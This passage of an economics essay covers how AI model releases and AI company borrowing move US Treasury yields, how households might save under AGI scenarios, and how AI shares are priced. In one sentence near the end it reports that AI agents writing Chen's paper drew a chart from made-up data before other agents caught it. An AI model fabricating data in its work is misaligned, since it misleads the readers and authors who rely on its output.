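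By their calculation, an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of federal debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent. That would lower ordinary Treasury yields by around 0.7 points, though the same post also gives a figure of 1.01 points. The calculation already assumes that faster growth raises real interest rates, which cuts the gain roughly in half. In the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, which covered 17 AI model releases, 10-year yields fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. If yields fell because investors expected growth to improve the government's finances, they would only have had to raise their growth forecasts by a little over 0.01 points per release. That is easier to believe than a cut of 0.049 points per release.

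However, Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US government default barely moved around releases. If the releases had made only the government look safer, the gap between company and government bond yields should have widened around the 17 that brought forecasts forward. It did not, but that may be because AI made companies look safer too. Kung and colleagues acknowledge that Congress could also give the windfall away, as it did when the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. The budget estimates are also for ordinary growth. In a boom with falling wages, income would move from pay, which the United States taxes heavily, to profits and unsold shares, which it taxes less.

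None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell on good news about AI progress but did not rise on bad news. The bad news may not really have been bad. Metaculus forecasts also give a probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. This probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 releases when the forecast arrival of general AI moved later, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

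### Open-weight models and the opposite result

Almost all the models in the original study were closed, meaning that their makers sell access to the trained model but don't release it. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases from late 2022 to 2025. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the median change in long-term Treasury yields was about -0.1 percentage points for closed models, +0.1 points for open ones, and roughly zero for all 47 together.

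The difference between the two groups is the most precise of these findings. The rise around open releases is sometimes hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. Distance from the frontier of AI performance did not explain the difference, and whether an open model came from China did not matter either. TIPS moved in the same directions, but less.

Closed and open models use much the same technology, so investors may be reacting to who will profit from it. A closed model may direct most of the gains to one company and its shareholders. An open one lets firms everywhere use AI cheaply, and some may borrow to build their own computing systems, which would push rates up. That interpretation fits the explanations about worried workers and wealthy savers better than the fiscal one, because the government can tax growth from open models too. The release dates may also have coincided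 by chance with other news that moved yields.

Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, but Andrews and Farboodi got their strongest result from comparing these two groups. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight, yields still fell around releases that moved the date earlier, though the statistical evidence was weaker. With so few releases, the choice of which models count as major can change the result.

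### How far yields rose in 2026

The 10-year Treasury yield was about 4.3 percent in early 2026 and 4.5 percent in early summer, according to Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026). Around the start of October it reached 5.34 percent, the highest since 2002, and the 30-year yield reached 5.69 percent, as reported in The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). By 23 November the 30-year yield had fallen to 5.295 percent, still above its February low of 4.632 percent, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

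On 3 December the 10-year yield was 5.07 percent and the 30-year yield was 5.42 percent. Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a Chinese market report, puts the 10-year real yield that day at 2.93 percent and the 30-year at 3.31 percent. The 30-year real yield had been 2.75 percent at the end of March and about 3 percent in August. The rise since the end of March cut the value of an inflation-adjusted payment due in thirty years by about 15 percent.

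The gap between ordinary and real yields was only about 2.1 percentage points, so investors did not seem to expect much long-run inflation. Most of the rise in yields must have had another cause, and analysts have offered at least four explanations besides faster growth.

### Wars, central banks and deficits

War and oil had a limited direct effect on bond yields. Robertson's August analysis for Reuters, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026), reported that inflation expectations were broadly steady despite the conflict with Iran. Oil did push up European yields in late November, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026). If a central bank fears that higher oil prices will cause inflation, it may raise interest rates, and real yields can then rise even if investors trust it to control inflation.

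In early December, investors fully expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by 0.25 percentage points on 9 December, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). Two-year TIPS yielded 2.81 percent that week, almost as much as ten-year TIPS. The Fed's policy largely determines two-year yields, so tight monetary policy could explain much of the level of real yields, but less of the extra return on thirty-year bonds.

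BNP Paribas Asset Management notes that investors' forecasts of the Fed's long-run rate have also risen, to their highest since 2011. The rise began in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and the firm thinks AI is probably one of the reasons. But the Fed was also fighting high inflation at the time, so the timing is weak evidence that AI contributed.

Governments were borrowing heavily as well. Robertson put the US deficit for 2026 at about 6 percent of GDP, or $1.9 trillion. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors pay less extra for the safety of Treasuries than they used to and sell them on bad news about the budget. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, compares American saving with investment and concludes that the deficit explains the rise in yields far better than AI does.

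### How AI companies' borrowing affects Treasury yields

AI companies have borrowed to build data centers faster than their cash flow allows. Estimates of the total depend on which companies and debts count. Robertson reported that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Pound Sterling Live, estimated all AI-related debt at $489 billion so far in 2026, compared with $322 billion in 2025.

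Much of this debt is very long-term. Data centers last long enough for companies to finance them with loans of 30 to 50 years, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve*. Higher yields hardly deter these companies, because they pay 5.5 to 7 percent and have earned almost 18 percent a year on average from their investments over two decades. Their bonds compete with Treasuries for insurers, pension funds and other buyers that can hold only so much long-term debt. To take on more, these buyers want a higher term premium, the extra yield for the risk of holding a long-term bond. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated in February that AI borrowing in 2026 could add an eighth as much interest-rate risk to the market as the Treasury's own bonds.

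Economists at AMRO, a public body that monitors Asian economies, studied how US Treasury yields responded to 14 bond sales by five large AI companies between January 2023 and October 2026. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the 10-year yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more on days when a company announced a sale than on other days. Real yields accounted for 0.031 points of this, and expected inflation hardly changed. The term premium rose by 0.025 points.

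If none of these increases reversed, the increases from 14 announcements would add up to about 0.53 points over nearly four years. The true effect could be larger, since investors often expect big sales before they are announced. It could also be smaller, because a company that expects yields to rise has a reason to sell its bonds before they do.

MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) casts doubt on whether AI debt competes so directly with Treasuries. Investors have begun to demand a larger yield premium over Treasuries from many AI companies. As these companies' bonds become less like government debt, buyers are less likely to treat one as a substitute for the other. PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* notes that in May the average duration of two broad US bond indexes was well below its post-pandemic peak.

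PIMCO also questions whether growth from AI should raise yields. Share prices imply that a small group of owners will get most of the gains, and everyone else may save more because the transition is uncertain. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* adds that faster growth could improve public finances and so lower long-term yields, much as Kung and colleagues argue.

### Dividing up the rise

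Strategists at the Dutch bank ING ranked inflation and deficits as the main causes of the recent rise in long yields and estimated that AI explained about a fifth of it. The News International reports that they attributed 70 percent of AI's share to expectations of higher productivity and 25 percent to AI companies' debt. The 10-year yield rose by about 1.04 points from early 2026 to its peak. If ING's proportions apply to that rise, AI added about 0.21 points, including 0.15 from productivity expectations and 0.05 from AI companies' debt. These figures are rough judgments, and AMRO's results suggest that borrowing may have mattered more.

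If expected AI investment has been holding bond yields up, yields should drop when the outlook for AI worsens. Two market falls in the autumn gave mixed evidence of this. On 15 October, 10-year yields dropped by 0.09 percentage points, even though two reports that day showed higher inflation than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes the drop to a scare over AI. But Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that long yields hardly moved in early November, when AI shares fell on worries about tighter rules for data centers. One day and one week are too little evidence to settle the question, particularly since other news may have offset AI's effect in either case.

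Many of these analysts work for firms with positions in the market. PIMCO, BNP Paribas Asset Management and TwentyFour manage bonds for clients. ING and Goldman Sachs trade bonds and can earn fees from the companies that issue them. MSCI sells indexes and analysis to investors, and Brooks and Yardeni sell subscriptions to their research. AMRO and the Dallas Fed are public institutions. Robertson's article also includes the views of several investors. Vivek Paul of BlackRock blamed almost unprecedented competition for capital, while Al Cattermole of Mirabaud thought defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more than AI in Europe. Ashok Bhatia of Neuberger was cautious about long bonds because of government finances.

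### Falls around releases within a rising market

Yields can fall around every AI model release and still end the year higher. If eight releases each lower yields by 0.1 percentage points, while deficits, company borrowing and the central bank add 1.8 points over the same year, yields rise by 1 point. AI can push yields in both directions, because a new model changes what investors expect from the technology, while an AI company's bond sale adds to the debt they must hold. Andrews and Farboodi's data also end in December 2025, before most of the rise, and investors may have reacted differently to the models of 2026.

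The falls in yields around AI model releases are mainly evidence that bond investors notice AI, contrary to the suspicion that traders had given it no thought. They are poor evidence that bonds underprice it. If yields fell because workers were worried or because government debt looked safer, investors may expect more growth than the level of yields implies under the Ramsey rule. If the simple model is right, investors became more skeptical of transformation as AI models improved, and anyone who drew the opposite conclusion from the same releases would have more reason to think bonds underprice it.

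The 2026 rise is better evidence, but only a small part of it seems to come from growth expectations. The 0.15 points derived from ING's estimate imply 0.15 points more growth a year if γ = 1, or just under 0.3 points at the measured γ of 0.53. Either would be a useful gain in productivity, but far smaller than an industrial revolution would bring. A 1.5 percent chance that money becomes worthless within ten years would also raise a 10-year yield by 0.15 points.

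The 30-year real yield rose by 1.7 percentage points between the end of 2022 and 3 December 2026. If ING's proportions held throughout, growth expectations from AI would account for about 0.24 points of that rise. In Chow and colleagues' 2023 model, a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points, so 0.24 points corresponds to a chance of roughly 5 percent. Someone who accepts that model and puts the chance at 20 percent or more should still consider long bonds overpriced. The case is much weaker if good news about AI also lowers yields by making government debt safer or increasing saving, because this could largely offset the effect of higher growth expectations.

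## How much to save when the future may be rich, poor or cut short

A household can't learn from bond prices which future to expect, so it has to decide how much to save while several futures are still possible. Among people who take advanced AI seriously, some have stopped saving because they expect the money to be useless, some save more because they expect pay to collapse, and some save as before.

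### Why some people save less

Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October 2026, he told a podcast that he still has a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, from his Google job but has paid nothing into it for ten years (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). When the host asked whether there was more than a 50 percent chance that humans won't be around in ten years, Soares said that was how it looked.

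Soares's only reason for not saving is extinction. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a 2026 blog post, adds abundance. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches educated people at every measurable mental task. The post argues that if AGI goes well, people will be so much richer in 2040 that the money saved by skipping a family trip to Italy now will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. It concludes that they should take the trip now, and that people in their thirties or younger will usually benefit more from spending a dollar today than after 2050.

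Soares last contributed about ten years ago. Humanity has survived the decade since, so money saved in 2016 could have been spent in 2026. This is weak evidence about the next ten years, because AI is far more capable now, but anyone who stops saving too early will have less to spend later.

### Why others save more

Besides extinction and shared abundance, there could be an economic boom in which wages fall. L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that money will buy more once AI can replace human work. At present, money often fails to buy talent. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had much more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. The best people are rare and hard to recognize, and many care more about a mission than about pay. AI would remove these obstacles, because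 anyone who can afford the computers could run as many copies of the best AI researcher as they like.

If AI replaces labor, most people also lose their bargaining power. Governments have had reasons to look after their citizens, since they needed educated workers to make the state rich and strong, and feared strikes. Those reasons would weaken, and L Rudolf L doubts that voters would force a large redistribution of wealth. Historically, big falls in inequality came from wars, revolutions, state collapse and plagues. Without such redistribution, people who own capital when AI replaces labor would keep their lead permanently.

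L Rudolf L did not mean the argument as financial advice, and later added a note saying the main point was society's weaker incentive to care about people. The argument supports saving only if owners keep their wealth, which the French nobility, for example, did not.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how wages could fall while the economy booms. Workers need machines, buildings and transport to be productive. If companies can add AI workers much faster than they can build railways, each additional worker adds less to output, and human wages fall sharply.

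In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), Benjamin Todd, who used to run the careers organization 80,000 Hours, advises people to build up large savings as a buffer. He gave further reasons in the Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025). One is that saving too much is a smaller mistake than saving too little. Someone who spends 20 percent more for five years gets perhaps an extra holiday each year, but someone who spends everything and then sees no AGI has no pension. Another is that the rush to build computers and robots could make capital so scarce that savings grow a hundredfold. The money might also buy things nobody can buy today, such as a much longer life. Maresca's 2025 model takes this motive for saving to its extreme, with households racing to own capital before AI arrives.

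Supporters of saving can point to the labor share, the percentage of output that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. In American nonfarm business, it fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026). It fell again to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026). In early 2000 it was 63.9 percent, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). At the 2000 share, workers would receive 21 percent more for the same output.

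But most of this fall came before modern AI. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker trade unions and globalization, among other causes, while Scheid (2026) attributes part of the latest drop to AI. In the third quarter, hourly pay was up 0.7 percent after inflation from a year earlier, while output per hour was up 2.4 percent, so workers are getting a smaller share of a growing total. The figures show that pay can grow more slowly than output, which is a reason to own some capital, but they are weak evidence that wages will fall outright.

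### Why Kaufman carries on as before

Jeff Kaufman works on detecting dangerous pathogens and thinks AI could seriously change society within two to five years. Kaufman plans for this at work but mostly ignores it at home, and still saves for retirement. In most futures with extremely capable AI, Kaufman expects people to end up rich or dead however much they saved. Personal choices matter most if AI turns out no more transformative than the internet, so Kaufman prepares for that.

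The choice between spending and saving affects even the futures that end in catastrophe, because people enjoy what they spend beforehand. The sensible rule of ignoring futures that a choice can't affect therefore doesn't exclude them. A dollar spent this year does some good in every future, while a saved dollar does good only in those where its owner is alive and can use it. Like the case for spending, Kaufman's argument leaves out the boom with falling wages.

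### Weighing the six futures for one household

The household from the earlier examples spends all of its $40,000 annual pay and has $200,000 in savings. Suppose its pay stops in twenty years and its members live for another twenty-five. If the savings earn 3.5 percent a year after inflation, they double to $400,000 by the time the pay stops, enough to provide $24,000 a year. With a public pension of $16,000 a year, the household can keep spending $40,000.

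Suppose also that the household was content with this plan before it thought about AI. A dollar left in savings becomes two dollars, so if the household cared about its later wellbeing as much as its present wellbeing, it would already be saving more. Its contentment implies that it gives the later years half the weight. The value of a saved dollar, compared with a dollar spent now, is then

$$V=\sum_i p_i \times \tfrac{1}{2}R_i \times \frac{40{,}000}{c_i}$$

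where $p_i$ is the chance of each future, $R_i$ is what the dollar grows to and $c_i$ is the household's yearly spending in that future. The last fraction is marginal utility with γ = 1, which economists call log utility. If $V$ is above 1, the household should save more than it planned. If it is below 1, it should save less.

The returns and spending in the other futures are assumptions:

- In an AI bust, the savings are worth no more in twenty years than they are today.
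- In a boom with wages holding, the savings triple, and so does the household's spending.
- In a boom with wages falling, the savings triple within ten years, but pay and pension disappear. The $600,000 has to last thirty-five years, at $30,000 a year.
- In a political rupture, the household loses half its savings and half its spending.

| Future | $1 saved becomes | Yearly spending | Value of the saved dollar | Mixed odds | Pay collapse more likely | Even odds of catastrophe |
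|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | $2.00 | $40,000 | 1.00 | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| AI bust | $1.00 | $28,000 | 0.71 | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Boom, wages holding | $3.00 | $120,000 | 0.50 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Boom, wages falling | $3.00 | $30,000 | 2.00 | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| Political rupture | $0.50 | $20,000 | 0.50 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Human catastrophe | Nothing | None | 0 | 15% | 15% | 50% |
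| **Total ($V$)** | | | | **0.88** | **1.03** | **0.50** |

With the mixed odds, the household should save slightly less than it planned, drawing roughly $1,600 a year from savings while it works, which raises its spending by 4 percent. In the interview, Todd used a standard formula for lifetime saving and reached a similar answer. He found that even a sizable chance that money becomes useless justifies spending only 1 or 2 percent more.

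Each percentage point of probability that moves from ordinary growth to the boom with falling wages raises $V$ by 0.01, so the household should save more than planned if it puts the chance of that boom above about 27 percent. Each point that moves from ordinary growth to catastrophe lowers $V$ by 0.01, so the two effects cancel out for a household that thinks losing its pay is as likely as extinction. This is a better defense of Kaufman's habits than the idea that savings don't matter if AI succeeds. It also means that the translator, whose work AI may take over, has more reason to save than a nurse who thinks extinction is just as likely.

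If savings are the household's only income, the size of the investment boom doesn't change the value of a saved dollar. A commenter on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* objected that $1,000 not spent on the Italy trip might become $1 million by 2040. But if all the household's savings grow a thousandfold, the household is a thousand times richer, and each extra dollar is worth a thousandth as much to it. The saved dollar's value stays at 2.00 whether savings triple or grow a thousandfold, and it is high because the household loses its pay.

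The commenter has a better case if the money can buy extra years of healthy life. The post's author replied that expected returns of a thousandfold are unlikely for most savers, and that political pressure would probably limit how owners of capital could use them. The author narrowed the original claim to people in their twenties and thirties saving for a retirement much like today's, and supported keeping some money for emergencies.

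### What even odds of catastrophe justify

If catastrophe has a 50 percent chance and ordinary growth is the only alternative, the next dollar saved is worth only half as much as a dollar spent. The household should save less, but it should still save something, because the less it saves, the poorer it will be if it reaches retirement and the more each saved dollar will be worth to it.

Suppose any catastrophe would come just as the household stops work. Under log utility, the best plan is then to spend about $49,000 a year while working and half that in retirement. About $71,000 of the $200,000 stays invested for old age. If the catastrophe would come sooner, the household would have reason to spend more in the first years and rebuild its savings if nothing happened.

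The plan leaves nothing for retirement only when the chance of catastrophe reaches about 70 percent, and even then the household has its pension to live on. Log utility also assumes that people don't mind a poor retirement very much. With γ = 4, the value used for the translator, the household would keep about $164,000 if the chance of catastrophe were 50 percent, and would spend everything only if it were above 99 percent.

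Some people who expect transformative AI use a simpler rule. They estimate the chance that it will *not* arrive before retirement and save that percentage of the normal amount. Under this rule, the household would keep $100,000 at even odds of catastrophe, which falls between the answers for γ = 1 and γ = 4. The rule does worse with the mixed odds, where the two booms and the catastrophe have a combined probability of 40 percent. It would cut savings by 40 percent, as if money were useless in all three cases. The full calculation cuts them by about 12 percent, because it includes the boom in which the household needs its savings most.

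### Retirement accounts and early access

Many American employers add money to a 401(k) when the worker does, commonly 50 cents for each dollar up to a limit. Workers who stop contributing lose that match. A 50 percent match makes each saved dollar worth one and a half times as much in every future, which raises the total for the mixed odds from 0.88 to 1.32. If the employer matches dollar for dollar, the household with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe breaks even on its next contribution.

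The drawback is that American law adds a 10 percent tax, on top of income tax, to most withdrawals before age 59½. Suppose a worker who pays 12 percent income tax puts $1,000 of pay into a 401(k), receives a $500 match and withdraws the full $1,500 a year later, with no growth. After both taxes, the worker has $1,170. Taking the $1,000 as ordinary pay would have left $880, so the match more than covers the penalty. Without a match, the worker would end up with $780 and lose by contributing.

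A retirement plan's own rules are often a bigger obstacle than the early-withdrawal penalty. Many plans let current employees withdraw money early only for hardship or as a loan. Some also take back the employer's contributions if the worker leaves within a few years. Workers who lose their jobs can usually withdraw the rest, and those who leave an employer in or after the year they turn 55 can generally avoid the penalty on withdrawals from that employer's plan. Britain is stricter. Most savers there can't touch a private pension before 55, or 57 from April 2028, and an unauthorized withdrawal can cost them 55 percent in tax.

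Access matters most in the boom with falling wages, when the household needs its savings ten years before it planned to retire. A 10 percent penalty on $600,000 would cost it $60,000, or two years' spending, but that is much better than having no savings. A household that expects to need money early can contribute enough to get the full match and keep any further savings in an ordinary account. It could also use a Roth IRA, an individual account that people fund from taxed income, because the owner can withdraw the original contributions at any age without tax or penalty. Kaufman suspects that buying solar panels may have been a mistake, even at a good return, because the money would have been more useful where the family could reach it.

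## Holding a broad share portfolio, and what AI shares cost

If AI makes companies richer and workers poorer, a household's natural protection against lost pay is to own a share of companies' profits. American workers received 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter of 2026. If AI doubled output and halved that percentage, workers as a group would earn the same as now, but the remaining income would more than triple, from 47 to 147 for every 100 of today's output.

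Lenders, landlords, tax authorities and owners of private businesses would take some of that income, and companies would spend part of it replacing worn-out equipment. Shareholders in listed companies would still probably gain a great deal. Those with a broad portfolio wouldn't have to guess which companies would do best, because they would already own the chipmakers, the power companies and the banks that replaced most of their staff. That is why a broad portfolio is usually the core of a hedge against a boom with falling wages.

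### Gains that shareholders could miss

The hedge works badly if the profits go to companies whose shares the public can't buy. Suppose all listed companies are worth $100 billion together, and a private AI company takes half their business, so their value falls to $50 billion. When the AI company lists its shares at $50 billion, the market is worth $100 billion again, but somebody who owned an index fund throughout has still lost half their money. The fund must also sell half of its old shares to buy the new ones.

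Competition could also shift the gains from AI to customers. *Wall Street's AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month* (Duprey, 2026) reports a warning from Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS that AI developers may cut prices faster than their costs fall. A broad portfolio is less exposed to this than AI shares, because many of the developers' customers are also listed companies. But if every bank can buy the same cheap AI, competition between banks will pass most of the savings on to households. Lower prices help everyone who still has an income but do little for people who have lost theirs.

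Governments could also take a larger part. Huxiu's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that states are unlikely to leave such important infrastructure in private hands for long, partly because the office workers it threatens vote and organize effectively. It also discusses an essay by Feng Ji, founder of the games company Game Science, who wants everyone to receive a dividend because he expects that education and skills will no longer secure an income. A tax on profits to fund that dividend would reduce the value of a household's shares, but a household with a small portfolio could still gain overall because it would receive the same dividend as everyone else.

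### What index funds owned in December 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, valuing the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. SpaceX's listing had already brought Elon Musk's AI company xAI to the stock market.

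Anthropic shares first traded at $111.50 (Revell 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*) and closed the day just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors who got shares at the offer price had made 17 percent, while those who bought at the opening had lost 13 percent. Founders, staff and private investors had already captured nearly all of the company's rise to $1.5 trillion.

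An index fund buys a company only when its index adds it, and indexes have different rules. To join the S&P 500, a company must normally have made a profit both in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined (Roytburg, 2026, *If S&P Dow Jones rewrites its listing rules*). In April the index's owner asked investors whether to waive that test for very large companies and whether to shorten the required trading history from twelve months to six. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was profitable in June, according to Roytburg. In mid-November, *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)* (Terzo, 2026) still warned that the index could exclude Anthropic for at least twelve months after its listing.

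The Nasdaq-100, an index of a hundred large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, adds new companies much sooner. Anthropic is due to join it on 21 December, and the bank JPMorgan expects the funds that track it to buy more than $12 billion of shares, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh objects that these funds must buy at the market price, without waiting for a year of results.

In early December, an S&P 500 fund owned shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but none in Anthropic or in OpenAI, which was still private. It had a small indirect interest in both, because Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

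Owning the whole American market would not have added much. Huxiu puts the value of American companies outside finance at about $77 trillion. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic as a whole would be worth a little over 2 percent of that, but it sold only about 5 percent of its shares to the public, and many indexes count only shares that the public can trade. The household with $200,000 in a whole-market fund would own about $250 of Anthropic if the fund counted only the shares sold in the offering, or about $4,500 if it counted the entire company.

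### The price of protection in Chen's model

AI shares may be expensive because investors are too optimistic about AI. Chen's model offers another explanation, in which investors are frightened of it. They accept a poor average return from AI shares because those shares pay most after a sudden leap in AI that cuts their other income. For a share whose dividends rise by a factor of $\Gamma$ in the leap, the price for each dollar of yearly dividends is

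$$\frac{P}{D}=\frac{A}{1-A},\qquad A=b\,(1+g)^{1-\gamma}\Big[(1-p)+p\,(1-\xi)\,\big(\phi(1+\eta)\big)^{-\gamma}\,\Gamma\Big]$$

Here $b$ is how much investors value next year's wellbeing compared with this year's, $g$ is normal growth, $p$ is the yearly chance of a leap and $\xi$ is the chance that the leap kills everyone. In a leap, output rises by the fraction $\eta$ and the household keeps a fraction $\phi$ of its former share of output, which multiplies its spending by $\phi(1+\eta)$. Raising that number to the power $-\gamma$ gives the value of an extra dollar after the leap, relative to its value before.

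Chen sets $b$ at 0.96, normal growth at 2 percent and $\gamma$ at 4. The leap is the same wage-cutting boom as before, with $\eta$ and $\phi$ both at 0.5, so output rises by half but the household's spending falls by a quarter. The leap multiplies dividends by $\Gamma$, which is 3.2 for AI companies and 1.2 for other companies, so AI companies go from paying 15 percent of all dividends to paying 32 percent. With a 1 percent chance of a leap each year and no risk of extinction, $A$ for the other companies is 0.93, so their shares cost 13.3 times dividends.

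The formula gives AI shares a price of 76 times dividends. This is far too high, because the formula assumes that they remain as good a hedge after the leap as before. Once AI companies receive 32 percent of dividends, the next leap can't multiply their portion by as much, so the price drops to about 19.5 times the new, larger dividends. Allowing for this lowers today's price to 26.5 times dividends, still twice the multiple for other shares. The table gives more of Chen's corrected results.

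| Yearly chance of a leap | Chance that a leap kills everyone | AI shares, price per $1 of dividends | Other shares, price per $1 of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | 0% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | 0% | $26.50 | $13.30 |
| 1% | 20% | $20.50 | $12.00 |

On the same figures, with a 1 percent chance of a leap each year, AI shares return about 7.3 percent a year on average and other shares 9.9 percent, so the hedge costs about 2.6 percentage points of return a year. In a year without a leap, the gap is almost 4 points. In a year with one, AI shares multiply an owner's money by about 2.5 and other shares by 1.3.

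The premium exists mostly because ordinary investors can't buy the private part of the AI industry, so the market is what economists call incomplete. If the household could buy that part and fully protect its share of output, it would be 50 percent richer after the leap, and an extra dollar would be worth much less to it. AI shares would then cost only about 4 percent more than other shares, relative to dividends, instead of twice as much. Anthropic's listing opens a little of the private part to ordinary investors, but so far the public owns only about 5 percent of the company.

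Incomplete markets could also make people oppose AI that would benefit them on average. In one example, the household gains from 70 percent of leaps but would permanently give up 1 percent of its spending to stop AI development, because it can't insure against the other 30 percent. With γ = 10 and full access to AI companies' shares, the household would let development continue. Chen warns in the preface that the general proposition behind this example is wrong as written, though it holds if extinction is left out.

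The AI agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote everything except the preface and most of one appendix, and Chen corrected a few errors by hand. At one stage the agents drew the opening chart from made-up data, but other agents checking the paper caught this. The prices in the table do follow from the model's equations. The model's assumptions are a bigger problem. They imply a safe real interest rate of almost 13 percent if there is no chance of a leap, compared with about 3 percent on actual long-term bonds, so the comparison between AI shares and other shares is more useful than the price of either.

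There is little evidence that real investors think this way. Chen notes that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Faster profit growth explains part of that gap, and simple optimism could explain the rest.

### What data-center spending says about expected growth

Investors can also judge AI shares by how much growth the companies themselves must expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses company forecasts of about $755 billion for 2026 and its own estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the hedge fund Point72.

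They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just covers its cost. In their model, a company's ideal stock of computers and buildings rises in proportion to AI productivity. Spending rises proportionally more, because the company has to build all the missing capacity within a few years while also replacing old equipment. Spending in 2027 is expected to be seven times the 2022 level, which implies that AI productivity has multiplied by about 2.7. Without the large increases expected after 2025, the $381 billion spent that year would imply a much smaller gain.

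That jump alone adds about 5 percentage points to American output by 2030, or a little over one point a year. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If both happen, output is higher by 2030 by about 40 points according to the paper's introduction, but 58 according to its abstract. For comparison, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percent in total over ten years.

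Wachter and Wachter reach the opposite conclusion about shares from Chen. In their model, the expected extra return on shares over safe bonds rises by about 3 percentage points. Shares pay most in a boom that also makes investors richer, so they are a poor hedge and must offer a higher return to attract buyers. Chen's investors become poorer in the boom, so they accept a lower return. The disagreement is about who sets share prices. If wealthy people who live on their investments mostly set them, Wachter and Wachter's version seems more realistic, and a worker who fears for their pay could get the hedge cheaply.

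The growth estimate is only as reliable as the companies' judgment. Their spending in 2025 was about 1.2 percent of American output, close to the late-1990s peak of roughly 1.5 percent for telecommunications investment. The same reasoning applied in 1999 would have implied that telephone and cable companies expected an enormous productivity boom, but many of them went bankrupt. Technology companies may also spend to avoid losing customers to one another, even if they expect a poor return.

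### Bubbles that leave something behind

Investors can lose money on a technology that makes everyone else richer. In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) shows how such losses might be necessary for enough AI capital to be built. AI capital, such as a data center running trained models, does work that people used to do, so more income goes to its owners, who save more of it than workers do. Once there is enough AI capital, these savings push interest rates low enough to sustain it. But investors who priced assets correctly would never build that much, because the early returns wouldn't justify it.

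A period of excess optimism can get the economy there. Suppose a data center costs $100 million to build and investors value it at $150 million. Companies will rush to build more. When returns turn out lower than investors had hoped, the price falls back to $100 million and the owners lose a third of their money, but the data centers keep running. If investors are disappointed before companies have built enough, the economy returns to where it began.

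In the successful case, wages rise because companies also give workers more conventional equipment, even though workers get a smaller part of total income. A household with a job would gain from the boom AI investors had paid for, even if it owned no AI shares. This result depends on AI capital and ordinary equipment growing together, so it doesn't rule out the falling wages that worry Chen.

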